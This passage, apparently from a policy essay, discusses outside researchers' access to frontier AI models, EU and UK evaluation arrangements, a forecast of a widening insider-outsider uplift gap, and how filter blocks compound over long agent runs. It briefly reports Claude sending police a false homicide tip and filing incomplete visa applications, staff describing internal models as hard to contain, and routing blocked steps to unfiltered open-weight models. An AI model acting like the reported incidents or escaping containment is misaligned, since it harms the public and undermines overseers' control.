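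Companies that follow the code must also send the AI Office a report on each model, comparing the risks it poses with safeguards in place to the risks it poses when its abilities are fully drawn out. This is close to what Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI proposed in 2025, but differs in who can read the report. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary.

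### When the UK institute lost early access

UK AISI has no comparable power to demand a model. It has often tested new models before release because companies agreed to share them. This arrangement failed twice in September 2026.

Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first model that Anthropic released without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute beforehand, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). This may be partly because only a set of US organisations could use the model at the time.

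In the second case, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked the companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company replied to Kelly's questions, so the reasons on record are the government's. A senior official told *Politico* that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models.

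Delaying access for a close ally's testers did little to keep the models' abilities away from attackers, because the companies were already launching the models. Still, it makes some sense to fix weaknesses at home before sharing a model that can find them. UK AISI could presumably have used the public versions, but it would have lost the chance to find problems before release. METR did test Opus 5.5 before release, so Anthropic had not stopped all outside testing.

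The US government reversed its position within about three weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that companies could again give the institute early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said the institute would keep its pre-release access to models.

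A rule like the EU's would have helped only partly. The code requires companies to use independent evaluators but doesn't entitle any particular organisation to be chosen, so Anthropic could comply using only American evaluators. The AI Office is in a stronger position than UK AISI because it can demand access for itself and fine a company that refuses. If the White House objected, the company would have to refuse either the White House or the AI Office. The code lets companies redact their reports when national security law requires it, but that exception doesn't apply to access, and it wouldn't cover an informal request because such a request isn't a law.

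### US proposals and protection for researchers

The United States has no equivalent access law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR and Apollo, these evaluators would not need an invitation. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. It would mainly give access to the government, so academics would benefit only from what the evaluators could publish.

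Researchers who already have access also need protection, because a company can suspend their accounts or sue them. The EU code forbids legal or technical retaliation against the independent evaluators a company gives access to after a model's release. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company can delay it longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

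That limit helps an evaluator whose findings would embarrass the company. METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, by comparison, let OpenAI block conclusions that depended on non-public information. But the code doesn't protect an academic who sends two hundred harmful prompts from an ordinary account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. That would let the academic keep the account, but the filters would still block the prompts.

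### Access to test a model, but not to work with it

If companies follow the code and regulators enforce it, evaluators will have a better bargaining position. A company that must find qualified evaluators before it can sell a model has a reason to stay on good terms with groups such as METR. Evaluators could also point to the code when a company offers only the production model or a few days of testing.

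The code offers much less to researchers who want a strong model to do research work for them. Suppose a small non-profit wants Fable 5.2 without its cybersecurity filters to write simulated attacks for an experiment on monitoring AI agents. The non-profit isn't evaluating Fable, so it has no obvious claim under either access provision. If it got access by applying to test Fable's hacking abilities, the permission would cover only those tests, which is much the same limit as Apollo's at OpenAI. The code would also require only enough free access for the tests, which might need far less use of the model than a research project.

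A company can also avoid most of these duties by not selling a model. The requirement for outside evaluation applies when a company plans to put a model on the market, and the later access provision covers only models on sale. The code calls for lighter evaluations throughout development, but the company can run those itself. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept its strongest model for its own research, outside evaluators might have no right under the code to test it, and other researchers would have no way to use it.

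## Whether the gap grows when agents do the research

The European code helps outsiders test a model but not use it as labour. Using models as labour will matter more if agents come to do most research, because a researcher's output will then depend largely on which models they can run and how much. In *Model access for third-parties* (1 July 2026), Cleo Nardo argues that even a short, fixed delay in access would then leave outsiders further and further behind. Nardo's *Third-party model access* (2026) lists, among other open questions, how likely equal access is by default and how that depends on the speed of AI progress.

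### Why a fixed delay can cost more over time

Uplift is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. Nardo guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Outsiders would then always work with the uplift that insiders had three to six months earlier. The gap is the insiders' current uplift divided by the outsiders'.

Whether the gap grows depends on how uplift increases over time. If outsiders are three months behind and uplift rises by 1 every three months, insiders have 1.5 times the uplift of outsiders when insiders reach 3, but only 1.1 times when they reach 11. If uplift doubles every six months, the ratio stays at 1.4. The ratio rises only if growth is faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

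Nardo took a curve of that kind from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Each ratio below is the insiders' uplift in software research divided by the outsiders'.

| Date and milestone | Insiders | Outsiders, 3-month lag | Ratio | Outsiders, 6-month lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, Automated Coder | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029, top-expert-dominating AI | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
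| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Top-expert-dominating AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly all tasks, and superintelligence does so by a wide margin. Nardo put question marks after the outsiders' figures for June 2028.

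With a three-month lag, outsiders follow the same curve as insiders but reach each point three months later. Insiders reach an 84-fold speedup in February 2029, and outsiders reach it in May. In February, a project that would take 84 days without AI would take an insider one day and an outsider about nine days.

Outsiders reach each level exactly three months after insiders do, so the delay never grows. That delay may be acceptable for a problem that can wait, but it is much worse for one that someone has to solve before a company trains its next model. Between February and May, insiders would complete research that would have taken at least 21 years at the old pace.

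Nardo warns that the gap might grow from 2x to 60x, roughly what lags of three to six months would produce. Nardo therefore suggests that equal access might be worth more to outside organisations than ten times as many staff.

### The forecasts behind the table

The first date in the table matches a forecast from April. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They extrapolated METR's time horizons, which Kokotajlo assumed double every four months. He also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. The table's dates therefore depend partly on personal judgement.

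The group changed its method a few weeks after Nardo's essay. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate coding uplift because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies, that the uplift's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. An uplift of 20 in coding is compatible with one of 2.8 in software research as a whole because coding is only part of the research.

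The August version also takes into account that a company has to train a model again before it benefits from better methods. This makes a very fast takeoff less likely. A slower takeoff would flatten the curve and shrink the later ratios in Nardo's table.

The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), published on 10 November, points the other way. They used METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before to calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

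All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, which is more than a year earlier than the date in Nardo's table. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

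The November forecast is still uncertain. The forecasters published it quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong. Their simplest extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecast also relies heavily on METR's study of one company.

Whether progress keeps accelerating matters more for the access gap than when the milestones arrive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence most relevant to Nardo's argument.

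The same forecast also allows a rough estimate of the current gap. One version assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. Insiders would then progress 1.4 times as fast as outsiders who are six months behind. This gap is noticeable, but much closer to the first row of Nardo's table than to the second.

### Why the table probably overstates the gap

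Nardo warns that the table probably overstates the difference, because outsiders will concentrate on work that AI speeds up less than software research, such as policy, strategy and conceptual questions. AI speeds up this work less partly because it's hard to check whether an answer is right.

A small amount of work that AI can't speed up would greatly narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of a safety project consists of meetings, judgement and checking that people have to do at their usual speed. In February 2029, an insider with an uplift of 84 on the rest would finish the whole project 9 times as fast as without AI, and an outsider with an uplift of 9 would finish it 5 times as fast. The gap would fall from a factor of 9 to 1.8. If people had to do half the project, the gap would fall to 1.1.

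AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software because the time needed for human review offset the gains. Insiders and outsiders both have to review their agents' work, so a better model helps insiders less than its speed suggests.

The table also understates the gap because it assumes that outsiders can run their older model as much as insiders run the newer one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure is offhand, not measured, but outsiders clearly have far less compute. Nardo expects philanthropists to be able to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI labour if companies sell their best models without a markup.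 A large budget wouldn't shorten the lag, however.

The lag may change over time. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models. Either public models are falling further behind, or the newest internal models haven't come out yet. The next few releases should help show which explanation is right.

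Nardo expects lags to lengthen, mainly because governments will have a larger say in releases and tend to move slowly. In September, the White House's request to withhold new models from UK AISI, which Kelly covered, delayed that important outsider's access, though only by about three weeks. Competition tends to shorten lags, as Google's quick succession of Gemini 4 releases showed.

### How wrong blocks add up over a long run

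Safeguards can hold outsiders back even if a company releases its best model to everyone immediately. When a filter wrongly blocks a question in a chat, the user can rephrase it and loses only one answer. An agent may send hundreds of requests to complete one task, and a block on any of them can interrupt the whole run.

If each step has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked and the steps are independent, an agent has about a 37% chance (0.995^200) of getting through 200 steps without a block. These figures and the ones below are illustrative, since no company has published a per-step rate of wrong blocks for safety research.

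| Chance of a wrong block per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |

A filter that seems accurate in a chat can therefore make long runs unreliable. If agents take on tasks with five times as many steps, the company has to cut its filter's false-positive rate to about a fifth to keep the same share of runs uninterrupted.

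The damage also depends on how the agent recovers from a block. If it can save its work and repeat only the blocked step, a 200-step task takes 201 steps on average. If it has to start over after every block, the same task takes about 345 steps and a 1,000-step task takes nearly 30,000. Even with good recovery, a run that stops at midnight may sit idle until someone notices in the morning.

Filters respond to content, so blocks cluster in certain topics instead of occurring independently at each step. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects with 200 steps each, the filter might never trigger in 95 projects and block 10% of steps in the other five. The average block rate is still 0.5% per step, but 95 projects finish without interruption, compared with about 37 if blocks were independent. The other five have almost no chance of finishing, however often the researchers try.

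Replies to Nardo's essay suggest that something like this was happening with Fable 5. One researcher reported that anything involving pretraining triggered blocks, even work on toy models, but then checked the records and found fewer refusals than expected. Another had used about two million tokens on interpretability research with small models, including one with an unusual design, without trouble. A third triggered a safeguard when the model wrote about spiking neural networks, which imitate the signals of brain cells, but the same subject wasn't blocked in Claude Code or through the API.

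Blocks also cluster within a run, since a flagged file or an earlier message can trigger more blocks at later steps. The researcher with the pretraining project moved a long Opus conversation to Fable and got a refusal on the first message, possibly because of something earlier in the conversation. When earlier content is the cause, repeating the request is unlikely to help. Starting a new conversation might, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

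### When a weaker model takes over

Fallback keeps a run going after a block by moving the conversation to a weaker model for about an hour. The weaker model may therefore handle a much larger share of the requests than the filter flags. Suppose an agent sends 100 requests an hour and the filter flags 0.5% of those that reach Fable. On average, the filter flags one request in every 200 sent to Fable, and the next 100 go to Opus. Opus then handles a third of all requests, although the filter flagged only one in 300.

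Fallback in effect adds a second lag to the one outsiders already have. This may matter little for now, since Opus 5 was only slightly behind Fable 5.1 on Vals AI's research tasks, but it would matter more if newer models pulled further ahead of the ones that companies use for fallback.

The next table illustrates this by extending Nardo's figures. It assumes that outsiders lag by three months, that filters block 5% of a project (measured by how long the work would take without AI), and that the fallback model is another three months older.

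| Date | Outsiders' uplift without blocks | Weaker model does the blocked 5% | People do the blocked 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 9 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| May 2029 | 84 | 59 | 16 |

Blocks hardly matter while uplift is low. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of a project and people have to do that part themselves. At an uplift of 84, the agent finishes the other 95% in about 1% of the original project time, but the blocked part still takes 5%, more than four times as long. The same filter can therefore become the main bottleneck as uplift grows, even if it never becomes stricter.

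### Will safeguards matter much?

Nardo did not expect safeguards to contribute much to the gap, but said they might become one of the biggest bottlenecks for outsiders within 6 to 12 months.

Two of Nardo's reasons for optimism have held up poorly. Nardo said that nobody was complaining, and researchers responded with complaints. The identity checks that were supposed to exempt legitimate researchers still cover only cybersecurity and the life sciences.

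Nardo was partly right that insiders would face restrictions too. Anthropic is cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet, according to The Verge's report as summarised by AI Forecast Ledger. Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a real government website. A restriction like this narrows the gap in speed by slowing insiders whose experiments need the internet. It doesn't stop their agents from writing about malware or biology, so the difference in permitted subjects remains.

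One reply gives a better reason for optimism. Its author expects AI companies to rely less and less on trusting their employees, and to build systems that stay safe even if an adversary has an employee's access. The same systems would make it cheaper and safer to admit outsiders, especially for fine-tuning. If outsiders were far fewer than staff, they would add little to the total risk.

Researchers can also limit the damage by passing blocked steps to an open-weight model, which has no filter. If that model were six months behind the best internal one, the result would match the middle column of the last table, an uplift of 59 in May 2029 instead of 16. But even if its lag stays fixed at six months, the open-weight model falls further behind in uplift, on the same curve as any other model that old. Using open-weight models therefore gets around the blocks but doesn't remove the delay, and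 it works only as long as someone keeps releasing strong ones.

Much outside research will never need this workaround. Researchers who forecast AI progress, prove theorems or study small models may work for months without being blocked, and release dates and token prices matter far more to them than safeguards do. Safeguards are unlikely to widen the gap for every outsider, but they could widen it a lot for people who study cyberattacks, AI control or the training of large models. Outside checks of the companies would be particularly useful on these subjects.

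### If the strongest models stay inside

If a company never releases its best model, the lag grows by a day every day, and the other differences matter less. In Nardo's table, if public releases stopped in November 2028, outsiders would stay at an uplift of 9 while insiders would reach 1,700 six months later. Exempting outsiders from filters would not help, because they would have no access to the unreleased models.

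In July, Nardo thought it plausible that almost no one would ever be able to buy models newer than those available then, and later put the chance at "maybe 10%". As a test, Nardo proposed asking whether PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, could use Claude 6. Nardo considers a narrower outcome more likely than not, that companies won't widely sell superhuman AI researchers before they have built superintelligence.

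One commenter doubted that companies could keep up their revenue growth without releasing better models. Others replied that a company could keep its largest model in-house and sell smaller ones trained on its outputs, show investors private demonstrations, or use the model to earn money directly. So far, commercial pressure seems to have kept companies releasing better models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put stronger ones on sale since July.

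The question became more urgent in November, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The article cites more than two dozen people familiar with these debates, who described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests.

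The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not report how large the difference is on any test or how long the companies have had these models. But public results support the claim that internal models are ahead. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. The article is weaker evidence that companies will never release such models, because it describes a debate and neither company announced a permanent policy.

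Anthropic has since paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Outside researchers may then have to choose between a strict filter and no access. Because better filters could bring the models out sooner, these researchers also have a reason to want filters that are accurate and hard to defeat, not simply weak ones.

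The employees in the Axios article worried most about models that people can't control, and better misuse filters won't solve that problem. A model that escapes its developer's test environment could also escape an academic's, and checking the academic's identity wouldn't prevent this. Outsiders would probably have to work with such a model on the company's premises, under its monitoring, and only a few could do so at once.

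Some of the article's sources favour keeping the strongest models inside AI companies and selling products built on them, such as tools for science or mathematics. Like Claude Security, such products would be of little use to safety researchers, who need to set their own tasks and inspect the answers.

Keeping a model inside a company also doesn't remove the risks of using it there. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Without a public version, fewer outsiders could discover how the model misbehaves.

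Even many insiders might lose access. The reply that was optimistic about secure systems also warns that a leading company might confine its best model to a small, secret group of employees. Safety researchers at other companies wouldn't have access either, so most of the people best placed to work on safety could lack the model when they most needed it.

### What would settle the question

Companies could settle part of this question by publishing the date their research staff first use each model, alongside its public release date. If the interval stays at a few weeks, the six-month column of Nardo's table is too pessimistic. They should also count models they never sell, since leaving those out would make the average lag look shorter than it is.

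Outsiders can begin to measure for themselves how much a lag slows their research. They could give the same safety research tasks to two groups, one using the newest public model and the other using a model three months older, and compare how long each takes to produce work of equal quality. Dividing the second group's time by the first's gives the slowdown factor, and repeating the test with each new release would show whether it is rising. Nardo would call a gap small if the factor were below 1.2, meaning that outsiders would rather work 20% faster than have the insiders' models. A factor that stayed near 1.2 for a year would be strong evidence against the growing-gap argument, at least for those tasks.

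The most useful measure of how safeguards affect long research runs is the share that finish without a block, broken down by subject. An average over all requests would hide the subjects where blocks are concentrated. Outside researchers can log their own runs, but only the company can run the same tasks with the filters off to see how much better the blocked steps would have gone. It could ask an evaluator such as METR to do this and publish both success rates.

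The comparison also needs figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which know how often their monitors stop an employee's agent, how many of those stops are false alarms, and how long it takes to resume work. If insiders lose as many hours to safeguards as outsiders do, safeguards contribute little to the gap, however many people complain about them.
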